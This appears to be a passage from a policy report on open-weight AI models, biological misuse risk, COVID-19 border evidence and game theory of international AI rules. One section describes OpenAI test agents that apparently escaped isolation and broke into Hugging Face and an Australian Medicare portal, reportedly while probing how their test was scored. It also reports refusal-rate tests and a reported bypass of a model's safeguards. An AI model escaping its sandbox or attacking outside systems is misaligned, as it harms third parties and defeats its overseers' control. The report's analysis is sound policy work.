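In July 2026, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several other models a set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer than the other Chinese models but many more, and in greater detail, than the American models. CAISI recorded whether each model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

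CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, whereas the American models had the filters that their public versions use. The comparison therefore shows what an attacker would encounter, because a downloaded model comes without the company's filters, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully. In a separate test by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article takes this result from another news report, so it is weaker evidence than CAISI's own account.

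Reflection AI put 398 high-risk biological requests to each of 13 open models. SecureBio, which wrote the test, says a model should refuse all of them. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the requests, Reflection's own Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%.

All three leaders are American. The other ten models include all eight Chinese ones, but also Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American chip company Nvidia, so an agreement that covered only Chinese developers would miss part of the problem. Even Beam answered more than a third of the requests related to catastrophic harm. It also answered 97.2% of a separate set of harmless questions, so its higher refusal rate did little to hinder legitimate users.

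Reflection has a commercial interest in these results. It also made an odd choice of judges, using three AI models that were all versions of models in the test to decide by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal. CAISI and AISI jointly examined Kimi K3 in July, but only for hacking, so their work cannot confirm Reflection's biological result for that model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they found K3 helped with attacks on computer systems without refusing.

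Refusal rates mostly matter for people who use a model without modifying it, and CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse. A more determined user could remove the refusals and get answers from Muse Glimmer too.

### How a Chinese model became the baseline for an American release

Reflection had to decide whether Beam, its first open-weight model, was safe to publish. It judged Beam by its marginal risk, and for biology it mainly compared Beam with Kimi K3. K3's weights had been public since July, so Reflection treated the help K3 could give an attacker as already available.

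The company ran a small trial to compare the two. An outside firm recruited people who had no scientific or technical education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model and doing no laboratory work. Specialists had drawn up 14 criteria for a workable plan, and an expert scored each submission against them.

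| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would fall from 6.6 to about 1.1. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Reflection AI saw signs of a slight safety advantage for Beam but concluded only that neither model gave novices material help.

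Even that conclusion goes further than the trial allows. No group used the internet alone, so the trial could not measure uplift for either model. The median is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a single capable attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate of high scores from under 1% to about 45%. A trial this small can't show whether the result for Kimi K3 was a fluke or K3 gave substantial help to a minority of users.

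Reflection also considered written tests, refusal rates, an outside assessment and the practical obstacles to an attack. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it judged that the model added no material risk beyond that of similar open models. Beam could therefore receive this rating even if all the leading open models were dangerous.

The reasoning makes sense for a single decision. If K3 gives an attacker at least as much help as Beam, withholding Beam does not hinder the attacker and deprives everyone else of a useful model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much risk open models add beyond that from closed models, so a developer cannot assume that every release increases risk.

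This reasoning becomes a problem when many developers follow it. Suppose each will release a model if it raises novices' success rate by no more than one percentage point over the best model available. After ten such releases, the rate could be ten points higher, even though every developer followed the rule. Righetti's estimate of the yearly epidemic risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% after a gain of about that size, if AI also helps with planning. A rule based on a fixed limit would avoid this gradual rise. But if only one country had such a rule, its developers would have to stop at the limit while people kept downloading foreign models that exceeded it.

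Comparing models at equal levels of help also leaves out cost. Reflection says Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many similar models. A model that runs on cheaper equipment may bring advice to more people, even if the advice is no better. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

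Moonshot reasons in a similar way. It said of K3.1 Pro that it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". American closed models largely set that frontier, so a more capable American model could raise the limit Moonshot sets for itself. When Moonshot publishes weights, it in turn raises the baseline for American companies such as Reflection. This is stronger evidence for claim 2 than the lag figures alone, because foreign releases can change both what an attacker can obtain and what a domestic developer considers safe.

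### The American order of June 2026

Closed models are easier to control, as the US government showed on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a legal analysis, calls export controls on access to AI models unprecedented. Earlier controls had concentrated on chips and the tools that power AI.

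Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company objected to the recall of a product used by "hundreds of millions of people". The Associated Press called the order the most significant US step so far to restrict access to advanced models, in a report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

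The government's concern seems to have been hacking. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find weaknesses in software. The company replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. This is again marginal-risk reasoning, but with another American model as the baseline.

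On 26 June, the Commerce Department partly reversed the order. It allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved organisations ran and defended critical infrastructure in the United States. The second letter did not lift the restriction on Fable 5, but by late July the public could evidently use Fable again. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that Fable passed even simple biology questions to a less powerful model.

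A single government had thus made a company withdraw a closed model worldwide almost at once. It could not have done the same with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released four days after the order. Even so, the order cut off access to a level of hacking ability that people could not download elsewhere. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored the earlier Claude Mythos Preview at 57.2% and GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. Kimi K3 later reached 32% in tests by CAISI and AISI. One country could therefore contain the most advanced hacking ability for some months, if its own companies had it and kept their models closed.

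Semafor's columnist instead wants governments to prepare for powerful models that anyone can download. He thinks that Chinese open models cannot yet do much damage, which leaves time to prepare, and that governments could not enforce a ban on them. He accepts claim 2, but his argument gives a reason to doubt claim 4, since governments can prepare at home without a treaty.

### AI agents that broke into outside systems

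In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models. OpenAI had not intended them to attack an outside company. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

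The Australian government portal that OpenAI's agents entered belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This is a clearer case of harm across borders than the one involving Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York. Australian officials could strengthen the portal's defences, but they had no authority over how an American company isolated its experiments.

These incidents support claim 3, that the harm crosses borders, more than claim 2. The agents ran on systems that OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop them, and the US government could have required better isolation beforehand. Australia's safety depended on American rules, which might have been enough. They would not be enough if someone abroad ran similar agents with a downloaded model, because OpenAI could not switch them off.

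The break-ins were also computer intrusions, which an agent can carry out from beginning to end without any physical work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts hacking, where success rises fairly steadily as models become more capable, with biology, where models help a great deal with information but have a small and uncertain effect on the whole process of making a weapon. The incidents therefore give good reason to doubt that developers can reliably contain their own agents, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI can help someone start a pandemic.

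## Outbreak history and models of how pandemics cross borders

COVID-19 is the best-documented test of claim 3, that the harm crosses borders. Doctors recorded the first cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan, but most of the deaths and economic losses occurred elsewhere.

### What COVID-19 cost outside China

Official counts miss many COVID-19 deaths, partly because many countries tested few people. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number above what past trends would predict. That number also includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted health care. In *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026), the World Health Organization estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, about three times the 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

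Most of mainland China's COVID deaths probably came after December 2022, when the government ended its "zero-COVID" policy of lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine. About nine in ten people there then caught the virus in a single wave. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four national estimates of excess deaths in that wave, which ranged from 0.71 million to 1.87 million. All four relied on indirect evidence such as surveys, obituaries and web searches, and the reviewers rated them all at high risk of bias.

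Subtracting these figures from WHO's total leaves 20 to 21 million deaths, or more than 90%, outside mainland China. The calculation is rough because it combines different methods and leaves out the early deaths in Wuhan. But even the upper limit of the highest Chinese estimate, 4.4 million, would leave more than 17 million deaths elsewhere. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimate in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* that India alone had about 4.7 million in 2020 and 2021.

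The economic loss is harder to estimate. In January 2021 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected that the world would lose $22 trillion of output between 2020 and 2025 (Malay Mail, 2021). By April 2022 it projected a loss of $13.8 trillion by 2024 (Moneim, 2022). Serrari Group's *IMF Reports $3.3 Trillion Global Output Loss Since 2020* cites a far lower figure from the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, but doesn't explain how she reached it.

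China produced about 18% of world output in those years. If it bore the same share of the $13.8 trillion loss, other countries lost about $11 trillion. China may have borne more. Yicai Global's *Assessing Covid's Macroeconomic Scarring* puts China's lost output through 2023 at 12% of the level forecasters projected in 2019, compared with 14% for the euro area and just under 4% for the United States. If China bore twice its share of world output, the rest of the world still lost almost $9 trillion. Splitting Georgieva's figure by share of output gives about $2.7 trillion. All these sums include the cost of lockdowns, which governments chose, as well as the cost of the disease.

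The pandemic hurt poorer countries' economies most. Levy Yeyati and Filippini report in *Pandemic divergence* that the IMF expected 2024 output to be 3% lower worldwide, and 6% lower in developing countries, than it would have been without the pandemic.

### What travel restrictions achieved

Nearly every country restricted travel during the COVID-19 pandemic, but most acted late. *Effectiveness of International Travel Controls for Delaying Local Outbreaks of COVID-19* (Yang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) compared 165 countries over the first seven months of 2020. When China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, only 14 had introduced any controls, and all 14 were just screening arriving travellers. By early April, 112 had closed their borders completely.

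Countries that introduced some travel control before their first reported case reached their first peak an average of 36 days later than the others (95% interval 10 to 61 days). The virus still got into most of them. Governments that restricted travel early may also have taken other measures early, so the controls may not explain the whole delay, but the time to the first peak was still about 22% longer after Yang and colleagues allowed for population density and domestic measures.

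*Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* examined more than 1,000 border closures and found no evidence that they slowed the virus. The study compared similar countries with and without closures and accounted for domestic lockdowns. It found that national lockdowns were strongly associated with slower spread.

Both results could be right. Yang and colleagues compared early controls with late ones, whereas most closures came when the virus was already spreading inside the country and one more infected traveller made little difference. Grépin, Aston and Burns (2023), in *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined reviews covering 135 studies, about two-thirds of them models rather than observations. They concluded that restrictions on travellers from Wuhan probably helped for a while, that checking travellers for symptoms did little, and that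 quarantine worked only if it was long. Border controls were important in the places that eliminated the virus, but only alongside strong domestic measures.

Most of the places that had few deaths in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic were islands. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* lists only seven countries and territories with fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021 combined. Six were islands or groups of islands: New Zealand, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Barbados, and Antigua and Barbuda. The seventh was Mongolia, which has only two neighbours. The list in *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* adds Australia and Singapore but omits Japan, Mongolia and the two Caribbean states, so which places qualify depends on the method.

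Being an island was not enough to prevent large numbers of deaths, however. Msemburi and colleagues include the United Kingdom, Indonesia and the Philippines among the 20 countries with the most excess deaths.

China showed that a large country with long land borders could also hold the virus back, at least for a time. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal during almost three years of zero-COVID, then about 0.71 million more than normal in the wave that followed, for a net reduction of 767,000. The researchers inferred these figures from web searches about mourning and funerals, and at the highest estimate for the later wave, China had more deaths than normal overall. But the baseline is normal mortality rather than an uncontrolled wave in 2020, which would probably have killed many more people than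 the wave of 2022 because no one had yet been vaccinated.

The harm from closing a border is difficult to separate from the harm from a lockdown, because many countries did both at about the same time. Grépin and colleagues note that quarantine had important economic and social effects. Those effects last as long as the policy does, and a country that has kept a virus out can't safely reopen until its people have some immunity.

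### How much time a border closure buys

Restricting travel delays an outbreak by reducing the number of infected people who arrive. Suppose that infections abroad double every four days, and that infected arrivals increase at the same rate. A country that keeps out half of the infected travellers receives only as many as it would have received four days earlier, so it gains four days. Keeping out three-quarters gains two doublings, or eight days. The general formula is:

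delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of infected travellers who still arrive)

A 90% cut lets in one infected traveller in ten. Cases take log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings to grow tenfold, so at four days per doubling the delay is about 13 days. A 99% cut gives about 27 days. Each further tenfold reduction adds only another 13 days, although it is much harder to achieve.

More detailed models of influenza mostly agree. In *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, the delay also grew with the logarithm of the cut in travel and stayed below 20 days for every country. *Lessons from past pandemics* describes a model of the same pandemic in Hong Kong, in which cutting air travel from infected regions by 99% delayed the peak by up to two weeks and reduced the size of the epidemic by no more than 10%.

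Some simulations give much longer delays. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* cites one in which a 90% restriction delayed the first exported case by 11.7 days and a 99% restriction by 131.7 days. The simple formula can't produce such a jump because it assumes that infections abroad keep doubling. The delay can be far longer if the outbreak abroad slows before an infected traveller gets through, as probably happened in that simulation. A border closure therefore works best when the country where the disease started is also controlling it.

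The formula also suggests that travel controls may not explain all of the 36-day delay in 2020. If infections doubled every four days, 36 days is nine doublings, and travel controls alone would have had to keep out 99.8% of infected travellers to cause that delay. Few countries can have managed that in early 2020, so either infections were doubling more slowly or other precautions accounted for part of the delay.

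The value of delaying a virus's arrival depends on what is available when the delay ends. If a vaccine takes 100 days, a 13-day delay covers about an eighth of the wait and a 27-day delay about a quarter. To cover all of it, a country would have to halve infected arrivals 25 times, letting in about one infected traveller in 34 million, so only near-total closure keeps a virus out for long enough.

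A shorter delay can still save many lives, because most infections in a growing outbreak come near the end of the period measured. The table shows how many infections one initial case would lead to by day 100. The figures don't account for immunity, which would slow the largest outbreaks.

| Measure | Infections by day 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34 million |
| 90% fewer infected arrivals | 3.4 million |
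| 99% fewer infected arrivals | 340,000 |
| No border controls, but domestic measures that slow doubling to every eight days | 5,800 |

If everyone could get the vaccine on day 100, a 99% cut in arrivals would prevent 99% of these infections. But if the vaccine came 27 days late, the outbreak would have caught up, erasing that gain. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to reach the public, and factories then needed many more months to make enough for the world. Slowing the spread at home helps far more in this example, which fits the evidence that lockdowns mattered more than border closures.

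### Laboratory accidents

A pandemic could also begin with a laboratory accident. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* lists six escapes of the virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease related to COVID-19. One escape was in Singapore, one was in Taipei and four were from a single laboratory in Beijing. In the Singapore case, in August 2003, a student was infected while working on a different virus, not knowing that the SARS virus had contaminated the samples. Officials identified 84 people who had been in contact with the student, and none fell ill.

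The SARS infections linked to the Beijing laboratory occurred in 2004, after the original epidemic had ended. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s*, a study of bacteria that escaped from laboratories, includes SARS among the escapes that caused only short chains of infection.

Most laboratory accidents end before they cause an outbreak. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that American laboratories notified the authorities of 639 possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a worldwide count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Staff errors in following procedures accounted for 69%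 of the 309. The danger to other countries therefore comes almost entirely from the rare accident that releases something contagious and goes unnoticed.

The influenza pandemic of 1977 may have started with a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine. The strain belonged to a type that had disappeared from people in 1957, yet its genes were almost identical to those of viruses from 1950. A virus circulating since 1950 would have changed much more, so somebody had probably kept this one in a freezer. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* considers an accident or a vaccine trial the most likely explanation, but *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* cautions that nobody has confirmed either theory. Scientists first isolated the strain in northern China, but that does not show where it escaped.

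According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, laboratories in 18 countries received another old pandemic strain by post in 2005, when it was mistakenly included in kits for checking the quality of their tests. WHO and American health officials told them to destroy the samples. Nobody born since 1968 would have had immunity to the strain from earlier exposure.

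The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that a WHO group of 27 experts concluded in 2025 that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals. But the group noted that it had not received much of the information it needed to assess a laboratory leak. The Trump administration says that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and some US intelligence agencies, with low to moderate confidence, favour a laboratory accident. A leak would not show that anyone had engineered the virus, since laboratories also study natural ones.

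The virus spread in the same way whichever account is correct, but the answer matters for deciding what rules should cover. DNA suppliers that screen their customers might stop an attacker, but they would have no reason to refuse a legitimate laboratory that later had an accident. If AI helps more people do advanced biology, accidents could become more common even if attacks do not, though that is conjecture.

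### How an engineered pathogen might differ

Nobody has observed a pandemic that an attacker started with an engineered pathogen, so any description of one is partly guesswork. The clearest difference from past pandemics is that an attacker could choose where it begins, and might choose more than one place. COVID-19 was first detected in one city, which gave other countries a few weeks' warning. Border controls would do little for a country where the outbreak had already begun, and the delay formula would not apply there.

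An engineered pathogen would not necessarily be worse than a natural one once it was spreading. Someone might in principle make a disease more contagious or help it evade existing vaccines and immunity. But a change that helps a pathogen in one way may weaken it in another, and a pathogen that does well in a laboratory may not spread well among people. Many attempts might produce something that soon died out. Natural outbreaks are therefore a sound guide to how fast a contagious disease can travel, but not to how deadly an engineered one would be.

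Claim 3 also applies only to harms that spread. Nerve gas does not reproduce, so its effects weaken as it disperses. The sect Aum Shinrikyo released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands, but the attack caused no outbreaks in other countries. Some biological attacks also stay local. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another.

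A foreign AI model could help with a local attack, so the victim's government would have a reason to care how another country regulates its developers. But governments elsewhere would not face the same physical danger. The case for joint rules based on shared harm is therefore much stronger for contagious diseases than for most chemical weapons.

### What a country can do by itself

A critic of international rules can accept all this and still argue that governments should prepare at home. Early detection, protective equipment, clean indoor air and fast vaccines would help against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks alike. None of these defences requires a treaty or depends on identifying the attacker or the AI model that helped.

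The effects of masks, cleaner air and isolation multiply. As an illustration, if each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and masks and cleaner air each prevented 40% of infections, that number would fall to 1.08 (3 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the outbreak would grow slowly. Isolating enough patients to prevent 10% of the remaining infections would bring it to 0.97, and the outbreak would shrink. COVID-19 provides much better evidence about lockdowns and vaccines than about how clean air in most public buildings would affect a national epidemic.

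New Zealand is a strong case for national defence because it was one of only two places that still had fewer deaths than expected in 2021. China's experience is more mixed. It had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, while its controls were in place. Fung and colleagues cite an estimate that two doses of one of its main vaccines reduced deaths among people aged 80 or over by 55%, but Chinese vaccines worked less well against the later Omicron variant. The government did not authorise foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens, so it made less use of the time gained by its controls than it could have.

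Wealth did not guarantee protection either. The United States had about 932,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, although it was among the first countries to have vaccines. Poorer countries had fewer choices, and Msemburi and colleagues estimate that more than half of the world's excess deaths in those two years occurred in lower-middle-income countries. A wealthy country that defended itself well would still lose trade when its partners fell ill, and the virus could keep evolving among people abroad.

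Early detection is the defence that depends most on other countries. A government can test patients and sewage within its own territory, but it relies on foreign officials to report outbreaks that begin elsewhere, as the International Health Regulations require. Hearing about such an outbreak 16 days sooner would give a government more time than turning away 90% of infected travellers.

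## Theory of when shared harm needs joint rules

A government that relies on foreign officials to report outbreaks is affected by how those officials behave. But the two countries may not need a binding agreement, because the foreign government may report outbreaks for its own reasons. Claim 4, that separate national action falls short, therefore needs an argument about incentives as well as evidence that disease crosses borders.

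Economists usually begin with the idea of a public good, which nobody can be kept from enjoying and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A low risk of pandemics is a global public good because it protects every country, including those that did nothing to reduce the risk. Each government is therefore tempted to free-ride by leaving others to pay. Within a country, the state can tax people and punish those who break the law. The economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that no world government can tax or punish states in this way, so an arrangement between them must give each member a reason to keep it.

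Companies face the same temptation. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from Chinese and Western institutions, notes that an AI company pays for its safety measures while much of the benefit goes to others. Markets are therefore likely to supply too little safety.

### How national efforts combine

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities, in which the smallest or the largest contribution sets the level for everyone. Barrett applies all three to countries.

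| Form | What sets the level of protection | Barrett's example | Closest case in AI and biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | The total | Cutting greenhouse gases | Preventing laboratory accidents |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease | DNA screening; safeguards on downloadable models |
| Best single effort | The largest effort | Inventing the polio vaccines | Developing a vaccine against a new disease |

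The last column is an inference, although Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good. DNA screening fits that form imperfectly, because even if some firms don't screen, the others still stop buyers who would give up or get caught before finding one that doesn't. Economists call this milder form "weaker-link", and *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that states can design self-enforcing arrangements for such goods that leave the members better off.

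Safeguards on AI models are a weakest-link good only among models capable enough to help an attacker. If several downloadable models can give equally dangerous help, the least protected one determines how much help an attacker can get. An attacker gains nothing from an unprotected model that gives useless advice.

Vaccine development is different because one success can serve everyone. Researchers in the United States developed both main polio vaccines with money from a private charity, and the rest of the world then used them. But only the knowledge of how to make a vaccine is a public good, because a dose given to one person is not available to another. Blomquist and colleagues count fair distribution of COVID-19 vaccines among the things countries failed to provide.

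Free-riding should be least common with weakest-link goods, because nobody can make up for a participant who does too little. When a good depends on the best single effort, everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly supported this prediction. This is some evidence that DNA screening can spread without penalties. But the participants took turns, so later players could see earlier contributions, whereas a government often can't see how carefully another country's firms check DNA orders.

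### When one country can undo the work of nineteen

Suppose that 20 countries each host 5% of the risk of a deliberate attack. Nineteen adopt perfect controls and one does nothing. The result depends on how many attackers can move their activity to the country without controls:

risk removed = share of risk in countries with controls × share of attackers who cannot move

| Attackers who can move | Risk removed by 19 countries | Further risk removed if the last country joins |
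|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5 percentage points |
| 60% | 38% | 62 percentage points |
| All | 0% | 100 percentage points |

If nobody can move, the controls work like a sum of efforts, and one holdout matters little. Laboratory accidents are close to this case, since a careless laboratory in one country does not become more dangerous when others improve. The controls are a pure weakest-link good if everybody can move. Misuse of open-weight models is close to this second case, because downloading a foreign model takes no travel. Ordering DNA from abroad is probably in between, because parcels pass through customs and foreign suppliers may be slow or unreliable.

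The middle row also shows why getting started is hard. Each of the first 19 countries removes only two percentage points of risk (5% × 40%), while the last removes 62. A government asked to go early bears the full burden of its controls for a small reduction in risk, and it can't be sure that the others will follow. The last country can demand large concessions for joining.

Barrett's work on disease eradication suggests that even the last country with a disease may be eager to eliminate it. Once every other country has done so, the last one can eliminate the disease, stop vaccinating and save that cost permanently. DNA screening offers no similar saving, because firms would have to keep checking orders for as long as anyone might want to make a weapon. The last country therefore has a weaker incentive to adopt screening than the last country with smallpox had to eliminate the disease.

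Barrett thinks a treaty may also be the wrong instrument for weakest-link problems, in which everyone has to take part, because it binds only the states that join it. He points to the constitution of the World Health Organization, under which regulations bind every member state that does not explicitly reject them.

### Who would pay without an agreement

A large country usually has more incentive than a small one to reduce a shared risk, because it would bear more of the loss. Suppose a pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion, which is of the same order as the IMF's estimates for COVID-19, and a safety measure would cut the yearly probability of that pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. The measure would be worth $10 billion a year to the world. A state that would bear 5% of the loss would gain $0.5 billion a year, and one that would bear 25% would gain $2.5 billion.

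If the measure costs $2 billion a year, only the large state will pay for it alone. That state comes out $0.5 billion ahead, and the others receive $7.5 billion of protection for free. But if 20 small states each bore 5% of the loss, none would act alone, even though the measure would be worth five times its cost. At least five would have to share the cost for each to come out ahead.

Small states therefore tend to invest too little, while a large power may act without any treaty. If the price rose to $3 billion, even the large state would refuse to pay alone, but adding two small partners would make the measure worthwhile for the group. Those three countries could then reach an agreement without waiting for the rest of the world.

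Blomquist and colleagues describe great powers as a possible "privileged group". This older term refers to members of a group who gain enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what the others do. Great powers might set and enforce safety standards mainly for their own benefit and protect everyone else as a result.

Smallpox eradication shows that self-interest may not be enough to make governments fund a shared benefit. In figures that Barrett cites, eradication was worth about $150 million a year to the United States, while all international aid for the campaign came to $98 million over about ten years. The United States could have paid the entire sum and recovered it within a year. Yet voluntary contributions were "miserly" and the campaign nearly failed. A government may neglect a good investment if the benefits arrive late or if it expects others to pay.

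The example also assumes that one payment protects everybody, as a new vaccine might. If every country needs its own controls, a large state has to persuade the others to adopt them and may have to pay them. For instance, from 1990 industrial countries covered the extra costs of developing countries that joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

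### Two games and what they imply for enforcement

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, distinguishes two situations in which countries can fail to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they both kept it. In a stag hunt, each country wants to cooperate if the other will, like two hunters who can catch a stag only together but could each catch a hare alone.

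One number separates the games in this example, where each country chooses between restraint and racing ahead:

| What the two countries do | Payoff to country A in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to country A in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 3 | 3 |
| A races while B shows restraint | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A shows restraint while B races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, country A gains a point by cheating when country B keeps its word. Trust does not help, because A would cheat even if it were certain that B would comply. The agreement needs a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be more than two points.

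In the stag hunt, A's only reason to race is fear that B will. With these payoffs, A will hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Exchanging information or letting the other side see what is happening may be enough to prevent a race. The case for penalties is much weaker here than the case for talks and openness.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that even a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a "trust dilemma". They reason that if such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would risk war between great powers and loss of control over the system,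 so states that put survival first should prefer mutual restraint.

Misuse by terrorists seems closer to a stag hunt than military competition does, because neither the US nor China gains from it. But a company gains users by publishing a powerful model, and its government may value the influence this brings abroad. These gains can turn the situation back into a prisoner's dilemma, even though both countries have an interest in safety.

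Agreements are also harder to enforce in large groups. If two countries agree to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and one breaks the agreement, the other has every reason to stop complying too, so its threat to do so is credible. The threat is less credible in a large group, because members who abandon an agreement to punish one defector also harm themselves and everyone else. Barrett observes that other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States declined to ratify it. Easier enforcement is a reason to begin with a small group, but it doesn't mean that a small group can solve a weakest-link problem.

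### A model of a race between two states

Models of AI races have tended to support the more pessimistic view. In a 2016 model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, competitors choose how much care to take, and taking less improves their chance of winning. When one competitor cuts safety, its rivals have a reason to do the same.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In its model, pausing is perfectly safe. It is also temporary, so a state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first. Racing improves a state's chances of doing so, but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins.

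A safe win is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1 the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states C, which may be greater than 1. Each state compares its choices with this formula, in which s is its own chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins and r is its rival's:

expected payoff = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

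If two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. In the version of the model where small differences in capability matter a lot, racing against a paused rival raises the chance of winning to 82%. The expected payoff of racing is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6. Above that value, a state would rather pause if its rival does.

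Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these results for equal states:

| Assumptions | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but who will win is less certain | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

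If two equal states believe a catastrophe would be relatively mild, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and only enforcement could keep them from racing. If they believe it would be worse, they face a stag hunt, where the result depends on what each expects the other to do. If they believe it would be bad enough, each would pause even if the other raced. The same two countries could therefore need an enforced treaty, mutual assurance or no agreement at all.

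Unequal states may behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both took equal care. Racing while the leader pauses raises the follower's chance from 12% to 38%. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader's voluntary restraint would then not persuade the follower to pause, which favours an agreement that binds both.

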